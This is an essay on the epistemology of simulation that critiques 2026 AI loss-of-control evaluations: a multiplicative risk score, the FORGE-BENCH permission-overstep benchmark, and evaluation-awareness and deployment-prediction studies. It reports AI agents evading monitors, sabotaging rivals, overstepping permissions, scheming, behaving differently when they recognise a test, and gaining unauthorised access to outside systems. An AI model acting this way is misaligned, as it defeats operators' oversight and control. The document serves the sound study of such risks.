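Titelbaum's conditions are either met or not, so they identify only the extreme case, where a framework could not fail. When a framework could fail, as in the partly independent simulator, we need the likelihood ratio to measure how strongly a pass supports it.

### Attempts to locate the fault

Vogel's remedy is to forbid anyone to establish a rule's reliability by applying that rule. Cohen objects by adding an oracle to the story in which he tests his colour vision by looking at coloured cards and trusting what he sees. The oracle tells him that if his colour vision works a certain number of times in a row, it is reliable. Once he accepts that it has worked that often, he can deduce that it is reliable. The ban must either cover this deduction, which would prevent people from believing what their justified beliefs entail, or cover only generalising from past cases, which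 would allow the absurd conclusion.

Jonathan Weisberg proposes a "no feedback" rule. If someone reasons from a premise to a conclusion through an intermediate step, and the premise alone does not support the conclusion, the intermediate step cannot support it either. Cohen thinks the rule fails for much the same reason, but it works well as a practical check on simulations. Here the premise is that the code returned a 32 per cent failure rate for a certain agent. That alone is not evidence for or against the framework, and calling the number an outcome does not change this.

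Cohen answers that no single step is fallacious. If looking red is a good reason to believe that a card is red, then someone can reason before seeing any card that if it looks red, it probably is, and can do the same for every other colour. Looking at a card then tells them only which colour it is, so the reasoning amounts to "spinning one's wheels". The invented team could likewise have said before the first run that whichever agents the program generated, those with high scores would tend to fail more. Running the program revealed only which agents those were. Fumerton (2025) reaches a related conclusion in *Easy Knowledge Revisited*, that a satisfying solution must not let people gain assurance about a belief merely by justifying a second belief about its justification.

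Cohen concedes that his card test could have revealed a problem with his eyes. The colours might have flickered or changed as he watched, and the fact that they didn't is slight evidence that his eyes work. But if his eyes systematically showed him green for red, the test would not have revealed it. A simulation that runs without contradictory output gives similarly limited evidence that its code works.

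### Using one part of a theory to test another

Douven and Kelp argue in *Proper bootstrapping* that rejecting all reasoning like Roxanne's goes too far and that modest restrictions are enough. They draw on an older discussion in the philosophy of science, where "bootstrap" testing is a respectable method described by Clark Glymour. His starting point was that theories often contain quantities that nobody can measure directly, so scientists have to work out their values using the theory they are testing.

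Kepler's first law says that planets move in ellipses with the Sun at one focus, and his second that the line from the Sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. According to Glymour, seventeenth-century astronomers could confirm the first law only by using the second, and the second only by using the first. van Fraassen, in *Theory Comparison and Relevant Evidence*, gives a miniature example with three measurable quantities, A, B and C, and three hidden ones, x, u and z:

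- A = x + u
- B = u − z
- C = x + z

A scientist can test the third equation by assuming the first two. Subtracting the second from the first gives A − B = x + z, so C should equal A − B. If the measurements are A = 3, B = 4 and C = −1, the third equation passes. If C were 1 instead, it would fail. The scientist used two-thirds of the theory to test the rest and never measured a hidden quantity, but the result still depended on the measured values.

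In van Fraassen's reconstruction, evidence bears on a hypothesis in this way only if it meets two requirements. Some part of the theory, together with the actual measurements, implies the hypothesis, and the same part, together with other possible measurements, would have contradicted it. Roxanne's procedure fails the second requirement because she would have reached the same conclusion whatever the reading.

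A risk framework could pass a test of this kind. Suppose nobody can measure w, the rating for how weak a company's oversight of its AI agents is. The invented formula gives a failure rate of 0.02 + 0.24w for the company's payment agents, which the team rates 0.5 on autonomy and 0.8 on access. For its file-editing agents, rated 0.5 and 0.4, the formula gives 0.02 + 0.12w. If 14 per cent of the payment tasks in the logs failed, w must be 0.5, and about 8 per cent of the file-editing tasks should have failed. The team would be using one of its claims to test another, and a file-editing failure rate of 20 per cent in the logs would count against the framework. If the team's own simulator supplied both failure rates, they would always fit the formula, apart from random error.

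Van Fraassen also points out that a bolder theory can be easier to test than a more cautious one, because without the first of his three equations, nobody could test either of the others. Likewise, a framework can become easier to test when it adds claims connecting its ratings to something in the logs. But two claims can still agree because their errors cancel. Glymour had to require varied evidence separately, because otherwise some hypotheses would meet his conditions for being well confirmed when they are not.

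His formal definition at first let a hypothesis help to test itself, which *Bootstrap Confirmation Made Quantitative* says was later called "macho-bootstrapping". He ruled this out after criticism and made further changes in *Revisions of Bootstrap Testing*, but Christensen (1990), in *The irrelevance of bootstrapping*, argued that the revised definition failed completely as an account of which evidence is relevant to which hypothesis. The narrower point, that a test is worthless if every possible result would have agreed with the hypothesis, does not depend on the disputed definition.

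### Using the same data to tune and to confirm

Many climate scientists hold that data used to tune a model cannot also count as evidence for it. They call using the same data for both purposes double-counting. Steele and Werndl argue that, on the Bayesian account of evidence, there is often nothing wrong with double-counting.

They compare two simple models of how a quantity changes over time. The first is a straight line, with the value equal to the slope times the time, plus a starting value and some random error. The second is a curve that uses the time squared instead. The slope and the starting value can each be 1, 2, 3 or 4, which gives sixteen versions of each model. Calibration then means using data to find which versions are more probable.

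For example, suppose the observations at times 1, 2 and 3 are 3, 5 and 7, the error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, and all versions of a model start out equally probable. The line with slope 2 and starting value 1 fits exactly, and its probability among the sixteen lines rises from 0.06 to 0.24. Averaged over all versions of each model, the observations are also about 9.7 times as probable under the straight line as under the curve. The same three observations therefore calibrate the straight-line model and confirm it against the curve. Both results come from one calculation, which uses the observations only once.

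Steele and Werndl identify two ways this can happen. The versions of one model may fit better on average, as here, or the versions the data favour may have been more plausible beforehand. They find a case of better fit in a climate study by Harvey and Kaufmann, which compared models containing both natural and human influences with models containing only human ones. All the best-fitting versions included natural influences. Harvey and Kaufmann also used the same temperature records to narrow the likely effect of aerosols, small particles in the air that mostly cool the climate, to half its initial range.

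### Worrall's objection

Steele and Werndl take up an objection that Worrall (2010) suggests in *Error, tests and theory confirmation*. If scientists use data to construct a specific version of a general theory they already accept, he says, the data may strongly support that version without supporting the general theory. Worrall illustrates the point with a creationist who adds the fossils to the creation story. The fossils are a good reason to prefer this version to other creation stories, but no reason to believe that any of them is true.

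The example is convincing, and Bayesians can explain much of it. A creation story that could accommodate any fossils has a vast number of versions, and only a few match the fossils we have. Averaged over all the versions, the probability of those fossils is tiny. The straight line did well on this kind of average even though most of its sixteen versions fitted badly. A risk formula with many adjustable weights should be judged by the same average, because the fit of its best version is a poor guide to the formula in general.

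Worrall can reply that some of the data fix the free values and only the rest confirm the theory. Steele and Werndl answer that splitting the data this way discards information about those values. They also point out that if scientists are already certain of the general theory, no evidence could raise its probability, so Worrall's original remark is compatible with Bayes' rule. In a later article, *Model-Selection Theory*, they call the common intuitions about double-counting "too crude". Their case against banning all double-counting is persuasive, although Worrall's example is a fair warning about theories that can be adjusted to fit any data.

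### Why this does not rescue a circular simulator

This defence shows that data used to build a model can also support it, but Steele and Werndl's hypotheses are about whatever process generated the data. The defence therefore doesn't make a simulation built by a risk framework's authors evidence about the world. Suppose the observations 3, 5 and 7 came from a program that the framework's authors had written to follow a straight line. The ratio of 9.7 would still be correct, but it would favour the hypothesis that the program contains a straight line. The program would have produced the same numbers whether the real quantity followed a line or a curve, so the ratio for the claim about the world would be 1.

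Steele and Werndl describe a climate case with the same structure. If a climate variable's past behaviour is independent of its future behaviour, every model of the future assigns the past data the same probability, so those data can neither calibrate nor confirm any of the models. Using separate past data for calibration and confirmation does not help. Testing a model on irrelevant data even once, they write, "would be counting the data one too many times". Similarly, a team that tunes its framework on half of its simulated agents and tests it on the other half avoids double-counting but learns nothing about real agents.

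A simulator can contain real information if its authors calibrated it on incident reports, but it then raises the problem of old evidence. In Steele and Werndl's example, a detective finds an expensive earring and some strands of hair at a crime scene and says that a rich lady visiting the manor is the most likely killer. The detective has already taken the earring into account, so it would be a mistake to raise the probability of her guilt again because of it.

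Counting the same evidence twice is harder to notice when the evidence is reused through a simulator. Suppose the invented team devised its formula after reading fifty incident reports in which weak oversight kept recurring, and a reader who knows this gives the formula a probability of 0.3. The team then writes its simulator's failure rules from the same fifty reports, and the formula passes. The reader has already counted those reports, so the probability should stay at 0.3. The result could have changed it if the rules had come from fifty different reports, or from a set the team had never seen.

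Old evidence also poses a theoretical problem for Bayesians, as Glymour argued. If scientists were already certain of a fact before anyone proposed a theory, applying Bayes' rule to that fact cannot raise the theory's probability, yet known facts often seem to support new theories. Steele and Werndl suggest asking what someone would have believed without knowing the fact, although they admit that philosophers disagree about how to work out those beliefs. Van Fraassen thinks that attempts to solve the problem by using earlier probabilities fail, and adds that Glymour's own theory doesn't address it.

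### What people can learn from their own assumptions

On one view, a simulation is an argument. The code and settings are its premises, the computer carries out the steps, and the output is the conclusion, which can be no better supported than the premises. Climate modelling gives this view some support. Lloyd (2009), in *Varieties of Support and Confirmation of Climate Models*, notes that climate models do not test the physical theories behind them. A successful climate model does not confirm that mass is conserved, for example, because the modellers assumed it. Observations can test the model they built from those theories.

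Others think a simulation resembles an experiment. Researchers change one condition, hold the rest fixed and watch what happens, and they often cannot predict the result. They look for faults in the set-up and repeat the run. They also need a further reason to apply the result elsewhere, as experimenters do when they use one physical system as a stand-in for another.

Comparing simulations to experiments describes well how researchers work, but it does not make the evidence equivalent. A laboratory fluid obeys laws that the experimenter did not write and may not know, so its behavior can contradict the theory being tested. A program that computes every outcome from its authors' equations does not provide this independent check. The comparison is stronger when researchers place real AI models in a simulated setting, because nobody specified in advance how those models would behave.

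Even if every simulation were an argument, people could still learn from running one, because researchers don't immediately see all the consequences of their assumptions. The invented formula has several consequences that its authors might miss.

Suppose their guidance calls any agent with a score above 0.5 "high-risk" and says that about a fifth of agents fall into this group. Their simulator spreads ratings evenly between 0 and 1, and only about 3 per cent of its agents score above 0.5, because the score is the product of three ratings and multiplying fractions makes them smaller. The guidance contradicts the simulator, so the authors must change one of them. If they had searched seriously for such contradictions and found none, they could be slightly more confident in the framework, because the search could have found one.

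The formula also implies that agents scoring above 0.5 cause only about 14 per cent of all failures, even if the framework is exactly right. The rest come from agents with lower scores, which fail less often but are far more numerous, so an inspector who examined only the high-risk group would miss most of the failures.

Researchers can then vary their assumptions to see which ones matter, a procedure called sensitivity analysis. Halving the score's effect on failure, from 0.6 to 0.3, lowers the high-risk group's share of failures only from 14 to 12 per cent. But if ratings skew high, averaging two-thirds instead of one-half (as when each rating is the larger of two random draws), the group grows to 16 per cent of agents and causes 33 per cent of failures. The team should therefore find out how ratings are distributed among real agents before it argues about the size of the effect.

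All these findings are conditional. Lloyd describes how to state the results shared by a set of models in the form "if this structure holds, then, other things being equal, this result will follow", and the same form suits a single simulator. Such a claim can be true even if no real system has the structure. It becomes useful as a test when people can check its consequence. If the team rates a company's agents and finds that the ratings are spread evenly, the formula predicts that agents scoring above 0.5 will account for about 14 per cent of the failures in the company's logs. A figure of 60 per cent would mean that the formula is wrong.

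## Two AI risk frameworks tested in environments their authors built

Two frameworks published in autumn 2026 go further than the invented team's work, because their authors tested them on real AI models, which could have behaved in ways that contradicted either framework. But both sets of authors also wrote the situations and decided what would count as a failure, and some of the reported results follow from those decisions alone.

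### How the loss-of-control score works

Huang and colleagues start from theories in criminology and psychology that explain harmful conduct by a combination of motive, ability and weak control. They carry this idea over to AI models as three factors. Misaligned motive is the pursuit of aims that differ from what people intended, harm-enabling capability is the ability to carry out such aims, and monitoring evasion is the ability to do so undetected. They divide the factors into 13 aspects, such as self-preservation, cyber capability and deception, and measure these with 29 tasks scored from 0 to 1. After averaging the tasks within each aspect and the aspects within each factor, they multiply:

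loss-of-control score = motive × capability × evasion

A model with factor scores of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.4 would get an overall score of 0.11, and halving any one factor would halve that score. The tested models scored between 0.06 and 0.17 overall.

To test whether the score predicts anything, they wrote 20 scenarios in four groups. In these, an agent might extend its own abilities without permission, undermine a competing program, pursue a hidden aim, or work with other agents to get round a restriction. Each scenario has 20 cases, for 400 in all. The agents work in sealed computer environments with working tools. For a case to count as a failure, the agent must evade a monitor, which is GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model. A separate GPT-4.1 evaluator checks the logs and files to see whether the agent carried out the risky act.

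Across 13 models, the correlation between the score and the average failure rate is 0.84. Huang and colleagues also recalculate each model's score for each scenario, using only the three aspects that the scenario combines. The correlation is then 0.57 over all models and scenarios together, and between 0.51 and 0.64 within the four groups.

### What the score and the scenarios share

Every scenario combines one motive, one capability and one form of evasion from the framework, and Huang and colleagues specified the risky acts in advance to reflect all three. The 20 cases of each scenario change surface details but keep the same path to failure, so the 400 cases amount to 20 situations, all drawn from the framework's list of aspects. If the framework leaves out an important kind of loss of control, these tests could not reveal it. For example, operators might see exactly what a system is doing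 but be unable to stop it, even though the system evades nothing.

The definition of failure also favours multiplication. Whenever a failure means completing a risky act undetected, the following holds:

failure rate = P(attempt) × P(completion, given an attempt) × P(no detection, given completion)

This is a rule of probability that holds for any model. Its three terms resemble motive, capability and evasion, so a score that multiplies those factors suits the outcome before anyone runs a test. The outcome's multiplicative form is built into the scenarios, so they cannot show whether real losses of control have the same form.

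Some of the tasks behind the score also closely resemble the outcome. The two sabotage tasks measure how often a model that completes a risky job also evades a monitor, which is nearly how the scenarios define failure.

Other parts of the exercise are more independent. Of the 29 tasks, 4 use other researchers' datasets unchanged, 14 adapt existing datasets, sometimes adding new questions, and 11 are new. None of the ten motive tasks uses an existing dataset unchanged. In 22 of the 29 tasks, the model only answers questions or holds a conversation, while the scenarios require long sequences of actions. Most importantly, nobody scripted the models' behaviour, so the finding that short tests and long scenarios rank models in roughly the same order is an observed result. Huang and colleagues call the scenario results "independent long-horizon outcomes", which accurately describes the models'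 behaviour but overstates the independence of the scenarios.

### How much thirteen models can show

A correlation from 13 models is imprecise. The usual method, Fisher's transformation, gives a 95 per cent interval of about 0.54 to 0.95, so the link is probably real among models and scenarios like these, but its strength could be anywhere from moderate to very strong.

This calculation assumes the 13 models are independent. Five are versions of Alibaba's Qwen, and two come from DeepSeek. Models from one developer probably share training data and methods, so they provide less information than unrelated ones. If we counted each of the eight developers as a single observation and the correlation stayed at 0.84, the interval would widen to about 0.33 to 0.97.

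Sampling noise partly explains the lower figure of 0.57. With only 20 cases, a model whose true failure rate in a scenario is 30 per cent could easily show 10 or 50 per cent, which weakens the correlation. Averaging over 400 cases removes most of this noise. But someone deciding where to deploy a particular model needs to know which situations are dangerous for it, and a correlation of 0.57 leaves about two-thirds of the variation in failure rates unexplained.

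Huang and colleagues argue that capability alone cannot account for their results. For instance, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro perform similarly on the capability tasks, but GPT-5.2 fails less often. This is reasonable evidence against a capability-only explanation. However, they do not report how failure rates correlate with each factor or with a plain sum of the three. If evasion scores alone predicted failures just as well, the result would support that one factor and not the framework.

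### Obedience as a rival explanation

A model might also fail these scenarios because it does what it is told. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) raises this problem for research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. The paper comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and compares scheming research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. The ape researchers relied heavily on anecdotes until the psychologist Herb Terrace studied recordings of a chimpanzee called Nim and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting his signs.

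In AI experiments, the scenario itself may prompt the behavior. Researchers often tell a model to achieve a goal at all costs and leave open a route that most people would call unethical. Summerfield and colleagues say that a model that takes this route may be scheming or may simply be following instructions. They propose telling the same story with harmless content. For example, a model told to recommend one dessert might waver after learning that another was better, but nobody would see that as a danger to humanity.

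The four example transcripts in Huang and colleagues' paper show that the concern applies to their scenarios. The instructions contain the motives, which makes it hard to describe the model as pursuing its own. In one transcript, the standing instructions list the unauthorised act among the agent's duties, and the model copies it into a to-do list in its reasoning. In the others, the instructions give the agent a grandiose role, present hostile conduct as normal among its peers, or create an emergency with a ten-minute deadline.

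Obedience could also raise the loss-of-control score. In at least five of the eleven evasion tasks, the researchers ask the model to do something questionable, such as arguing for a falsehood or rewording a harmful request, and a model that refuses gets a low score. A compliant model would therefore tend to score high on evasion and also fail many scenarios, which would produce a correlation between the two even if none of the models had aims of its own. One of the self-preservation tasks has the opposite effect, since it gives a higher score to models that refuse a mission.

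Researchers could separate the two explanations by rerunning each scenario without the steering text. *SchemeArena* (2026), another set of scenarios for testing agents, uses this kind of design to distinguish the conditions under which agents scheme voluntarily from the factors that help them succeed after they receive guidance. Huang and colleagues report no such comparison.

They come closest with an experiment that gave one model, Qwen3.5-27B, extra training against the misaligned motives their score identified. Training against the three motives on which it scored above 0.3 cut its failure rate from 0.32 to 0.25. Training against only the highest-scoring motive cut it to 0.28, and training against all five cut it to 0.25 but did more damage to the model's general abilities. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the model's training and failures fell.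 But examples written and checked for safety may also teach a model to refuse dubious instructions in general. A comparison model trained on the same amount of ordinary safety material would have shown whether targeting the motives mattered.

They also told the monitor which forms of evasion the model was best at. The overall failure rate fell only from 0.32 to 0.30, a drop of about eight cases in 400. It fell by 11 percentage points in one group of scenarios and by 5 in another, so it must have risen in at least one other group.

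Huang and colleagues acknowledge that more realistic simulations are needed and that multiplying three factors leaves finer interactions unexplored. They do not consider obedience in their discussion of limitations.

### Agents that lose sight of the rules

Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, study a more ordinary problem, in which an agent exceeds its permissions during legitimate work. The authors, at a laboratory of the Chinese company Tencent, built a simulated environment called FORGE-BENCH. It gives agents tasks such as sorting email or planning the recovery from a failed software release, and it varies three conditions:

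- **Pressure:** the task may come with a deadline or a similar source of urgency.
- **Missing rules:** partway through, the software may replace the agent's working record with a summary that omits what the operator prohibited.
- **Unsafe opportunity:** the agent may gain access to a tool that performs the prohibited action, although a permitted way to finish properly always remains.

Ying and colleagues define loss of control as an unauthorised action that changes the environment. They apply fixed rules to the recorded state to determine whether this has happened. The main experiment ran five models on six tasks under all eight combinations of conditions, five times each, for 1,200 runs. The table combines runs with and without pressure.

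| Rules in view | Unsafe action available | Runs | Loss of control | Kind of result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 300 | 0% | Built-in |
| No | No | 300 | 0% | Built-in |
| Yes | Yes | 300 | 9.3% | Observed |
| No | Yes | 300 | 55.0% | Observed |

Loss of control, as defined, requires an unauthorised action that takes effect. In 600 runs, half of the total, the environment offered no such action, so loss of control could not occur. Ying and colleagues still report a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0 to 1.26 per cent for each zero rate in these runs, although more runs of the same kind could not have produced a different rate.

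These zeros also affect other figures in the article. Ying and colleagues report that an unsafe opportunity raises loss of control by 32.2 percentage points, but this is simply the average rate in the runs where loss of control was possible. They also report a "strongly super-additive" interaction of 45.7 points between missing rules and opportunity. An interaction of this kind is the effect of missing rules when the unsafe action is available, minus their effect when it is not:

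(55.0 − 9.3) − (0 − 0) = 45.7

The second bracket had to be zero, so the interaction equals the difference between the last two rows of the table. The same zeros halve the average effect of missing rules, from 45.7 points to 22.8.

In *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026), the chance that an agent escapes its limits at a given step is the chance that it attempts something out of bounds multiplied by the chance that the environment lets the attempt succeed. FORGE-BENCH withheld the tool, which set the chance of success to zero and also made attempts impossible to observe. A small design change, making the tool visible but blocked, would have made the zeros informative because the 600 runs would have shown how often agents tried to use it.

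### What FORGE-BENCH did find

The difference between the last two rows of the table is an observed result, and Ying and colleagues followed it up on ten new tasks. When agents faced pressure, missing rules and an available unsafe action, they lost control in 62 per cent of 250 runs. The rate ranged from 30 to 92 per cent across the five models and from 20 to 100 per cent across the ten tasks. When the researchers repeated the runs with the rules left in view and everything else unchanged, the rate fell to zero.

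The unsafe tool still worked, so the code did not force this second zero. The result comes from a controlled comparison of the kind that Summerfield and colleagues found missing from much of the scheming research. But agents in the first experiment broke visible rules in 28 of 300 runs, and half of those 300 runs involved no added pressure, so the zero does not show that agents always obey rules they can see. It may reflect something about the ten later tasks, such as clearer prohibitions.

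Another experiment tested whether shortening an agent's record is dangerous even when the summary keeps the rules. No agent lost control in 100 such runs. Ying and colleagues contrast this with a rate of 87 per cent when the summary omitted the rules. That figure comes from the same runs as the 62 per cent, restricted to the four tasks with the highest rates, so it is not a new measurement and does not show that the problem became worse.

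Ying and colleagues also used one of the five tested models to judge every run without access to the fixed rules' verdicts. Its verdicts matched those of the rules in 94.5 per cent of the 1,200 main runs and in all the others. This helps verify that the software recorded violations as intended. But the model was given the researchers' own authorisation policy, so the agreement cannot show that their definition of loss of control is a good one.

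### Is it loss of control to break a rule nobody can see?

In one task, the operator asks an agent to inspect a failed deployment and plan a return to an earlier version. The agent must not carry out the plan, and it must wait for the person in charge if a preliminary check fails. The check fails, and the software replaces the agent's record with a short summary. According to the summary, the objective is to recover the service, and a direct way to do so is available. The agent goes ahead, as an employee who had received only that summary might well have done.

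The summary left out a prohibition and also turned a request for a plan into an instruction to fix the problem. In another task, a request to recommend action against abusive accounts became an instruction to contain the abuse. The summaries that preserved the rules had the same broader objective, so the experiment isolates the effect of the rules. But it doesn't measure how often agents would overstep if a summary kept the original, narrower request and lost only the prohibition. I expect the rate would be lower, since nobody would have told the agent to solve the whole problem.

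Calling this a loss of control is defensible from the operator's point of view, because the operator had forbidden the action and the combined system of model and memory software performed it anyway. Defining the failure by its effects also means an auditor does not have to guess at a model's intentions. However, the agent did not disobey any instruction it could see, and nobody tried and failed to stop it. Huang and colleagues use the same phrase for a much more severe outcome, in which a system operates durably beyond effective human control. The two articles therefore measure different outcomes, and neither result corroborates the other.

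The agents' behaviour without the rules shows how cautious each model is by default. In the task about abusive accounts, Tencent's hy4-preview asked for approval although nothing in the summary required it, while deepseek-v4-flash suspended the accounts. Developers could use this when deciding how much authority to give each model.

The 62 per cent figure applies only after a fault that the researchers introduced. They do not measure how often real summarising software drops prohibitions. If it did so in 1 per cent of tasks, and an unsafe action were available in half of those, the same agents would lose control in about 0.3 per cent of tasks. The experiment is good evidence about what happens after the rules disappear, but estimating the risk in use also requires knowing how often they disappear and how often an unsafe action is then available.

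### Models that recognise a test

A written scenario can also mislead if the model detects that it is in one. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models transcripts from tests and from real use, and asked which were which. The score is the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each of the three commercial families the newest model scored highest.

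Li and colleagues say they measure only whether a model can spot a test when asked, not whether it wonders about this unprompted. Summerfield and colleagues also objected to an earlier study that used a similar method, arguing that telling transcripts apart as an outside observer does not amount to first-person awareness of being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, likewise warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured.

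There is evidence that recognising a test can change a model's behaviour. Anthropic reported in its 2025 study of agentic misalignment that its model Claude misbehaved more when it stated that a scenario was real than when it stated that the scenario was a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for scheming. Suppressing a model's reasoning about its situation increased its covert misbehaviour, and introducing reasoning about being evaluated reduced it.

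Vishwarupe and colleagues show how a difference between a model's behaviour in tests and in use can undermine safety claims. Suppose a model schemes in 5 per cent of test cases and its developer concludes that the rate in use will stay below 10 per cent. If the model schemes 20 percentage points more often in use than in tests, the true rate is 25 per cent and the claim is false. They also prove that an average over test-like and realistic situations cannot reveal such a gap, however many runs it includes, because a model that always misbehaves in one setting and never in the other has the same average as a model that misbehaves half the time in both. The gap does not undermine a claim that a model *can* do something in a given setting, but it makes a claim about how often the model will do so in use much weaker.

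If models recognised the scenarios as tests, this could bias the results of Huang and colleagues in either direction. A model might behave well because it suspects it is being tested, or badly because it treats the scenario as a game without consequences. Their score also includes situational awareness, on which the models averaged 0.71. If recognising a test makes models behave better, the most aware models would have higher scores but fewer failures, and the true link between score and failures would be stronger than reported. If models play along with scenarios they recognise as fiction, the reported link would be partly an artefact. Huang and colleagues do not report how often the models recognised the scenarios as tests.

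The comparison by Ying and colleagues is less vulnerable because the setting was equally artificial with and without the rules. Recognising a test is unlikely by itself to explain a drop from 62 per cent to zero. It may have contributed, since an explicit prohibition alongside a tool for violating it resembles a test.

### Predictions checked against deployment

Neither framework's authors compared their results with a record of real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI made such a comparison for a different method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply, so the situations came from users rather than the researchers. They used these replies to predict the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, then compared the predictions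 with the rates observed after release. For one model, GPT-5.4, they fixed the predictions before looking at the corresponding data from real use.

Across 60 predictions covering three releases, the correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But for GPT-5.4, the method did no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Both results are possible because common kinds of misbehaviour tend to remain common and rare ones rare, so almost any sensible forecast will correlate well with the outcome. The correlation of 0.84 in the loss-of-control study has no comparable baseline, so it is hard to judge.

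The method was more useful when rates changed. For kinds of prohibited content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it predicted the direction of change correctly 92 per cent of the time. Predictions based on OpenAI's usual set of challenging prompts, which it selects because earlier models responded badly to them, were correct 54 per cent of the time. Those prompts came from real users, so selecting difficult cases was probably enough to make them poor predictors of how often failures occur. Scenarios that researchers write to provoke severe failures are likely to be even worse predictors, although they may better reveal what a model can do.

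The simulated conversations also looked much more like real use than traditional tests did. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled as tests between 98.9 and 100 per cent of those from each type of traditional test, but only 5.4 per cent of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones.

Even realistic conversations can produce inaccurate predictions. GPT-5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies but later observed 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of the error to technical differences between the simulated environment and the real one. If a company with its own usage data can be that far off because of software details, failure rates from an invented company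 or laboratory deserve considerable caution. The method also reveals little about the rarest and worst outcomes, since a sample of a million conversations will probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million.

Some evidence from real use supports the scenario writers. In 2025, Anthropic had seen no sign of agentic misalignment in real deployments, but *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) identified 698 incidents related to scheming between October 2025 and March 2026, from 183,420 transcripts that people had shared on X. In some incidents, agents disregarded direct instructions, got round safeguards or lied to users. None of the incidents was catastrophic, but several of these behaviours had previously appeared only in experiments.

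This evidence partly answers the objection that scenarios show only a model's willingness to play a role. It doesn't show how common the behaviour is, because people choose what to post and nobody knows how many sessions passed without incident. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period while posts discussing scheming rose 1.7-fold, so growing interest in the subject probably doesn't explain the whole increase. Growing use of agents might explain some of the rest. The search also doesn't rank models in a way that could be compared with a loss-of-control score.

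More serious incidents have come from tests that unexpectedly reached the outside world. Anthropic has described four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. It found three by scanning about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity evaluations, and later found a fourth among transcripts the scan had missed. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a configuration error had connected the test environment to the internet in the first three cases. These outcomes occurred outside a simulation, and they fit the general idea behind FORGE-BENCH that an agent does damage when its environment happens to permit it. They test the specific claim about missing rules only if investigators can establish what instructions the models could see.

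Bouke examined 22 incident reports and 102 safety evaluations of agents from January 2025 to September 2026. In 20 of the incidents, the environment allowed an action outside the agent's permitted scope. In 13, the agent carried on when it could have stopped, and in 6 it could not have completed its task within the permitted scope. FORGE-BENCH tasks can always be completed within the permitted scope, so they do not cover those six situations. A closer comparison of incidents and tests would require records of each attempt, whether the environment blocked it, and when the agent stopped. None of the 102 evaluations reported all of this.

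## Testing a method on invented data with a known answer

The AI frameworks use simulated situations to test claims about AI models. Statisticians more often use simulation to test a method of analysis, and for that purpose invented data can be better than real data. Researchers can check whether an estimator (a procedure for working out an unknown quantity from data) gives the right answer only if they know that answer. With real data they usually don't, so they choose a true value, generate data from it and check whether the estimator's result matches it.

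Suppose a company offers the invented team its logs, and the team wants to estimate how strongly its risk score affects failure. The team can first generate many sets of fake logs in which the effect is 0.6 and fit a straight line to each. With 200 agents doing fifty tasks each, about 95 per cent of the estimates fall between 0.55 and 0.65, so logs of that size would be informative. With 20 agents, the range widens to roughly 0.4 to 0.8, and the team should ask for more data. This test is not circular, because the team claims only that its method works if the formula holds.

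### Benchmark data

Lehtinen and Raerinne (2023), in *Simulated Data in Empirical Science*, call such data "benchmark data". Modellers know the right answer because they put it into the code, so they can compare it with the output of the method being tested.

One of their examples comes from ecology. A metapopulation is a species' set of local populations, living in separate patches of habitat. Some local populations die out, and migrants from other patches may later recolonise the empty patches. Ecologists want to estimate the parameters of this process from records of which patches are occupied. Many used Hanski's 1994 method, which often gave biased estimates. Moilanen developed an alternative in 1999 and tested both methods on simulated metapopulations. He varied the size of the patches, the distances between them, the species' ability to migrate, its risk of extinction and the smallest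 patch it could live in. His method was more accurate than Hanski's, and it stayed accurate across more kinds of metapopulation.

Moilanen wrote both the simulator and one of the competing methods, but he had an objective standard for judging the methods because he knew the true values in every simulated landscape. Still, Lehtinen and Raerinne warn that the method's reliable performance may be "just an illusion" if his landscapes were less varied than real ones.

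How realistic the simulation must be depends on the claim. Santer and colleagues (2008) wanted to show that other researchers had used a faulty statistical test to find a conflict between climate models and satellite records. They simulated temperature data that contained no such conflict, and the test still indicated one. They needed to reproduce only a few properties of real temperature records, such as how strongly each period's temperature depends on the last. Showing that a method works requires a more faithful simulation, because the simulation has to include everything that could make the method give wrong results in practice.

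### Parameter recovery

Psychologists use a version of this test called parameter recovery. They simulate data with known parameter values, fit the model to the data, and compare the fitted values with the true ones (Wilson and Collins, 2019, *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*).

In their example, a simulated person chooses a thousand times between two slot machines, which pay out with probability 0.2 and 0.8. The person keeps an estimate of each machine's value and updates it after every play:

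new value = old value + learning rate × (reward − old value)

A second parameter, β, controls how consistently the person picks the machine with the higher value. Wilson and Collins simulated a thousand such people with different parameters and recovered both parameters fairly well, but their estimates of β were accurate only when it was between about 1 and 10. Large values are hard to recover because people with a high β almost never pick the worse machine once they have learned the machines' true values. The chance of picking it is about 1 in 400 if β is 10 and about 1 in 160,000 if β is 20, so in a thousand choices, a person with a β of 20 would look the same as one with a β of 40.

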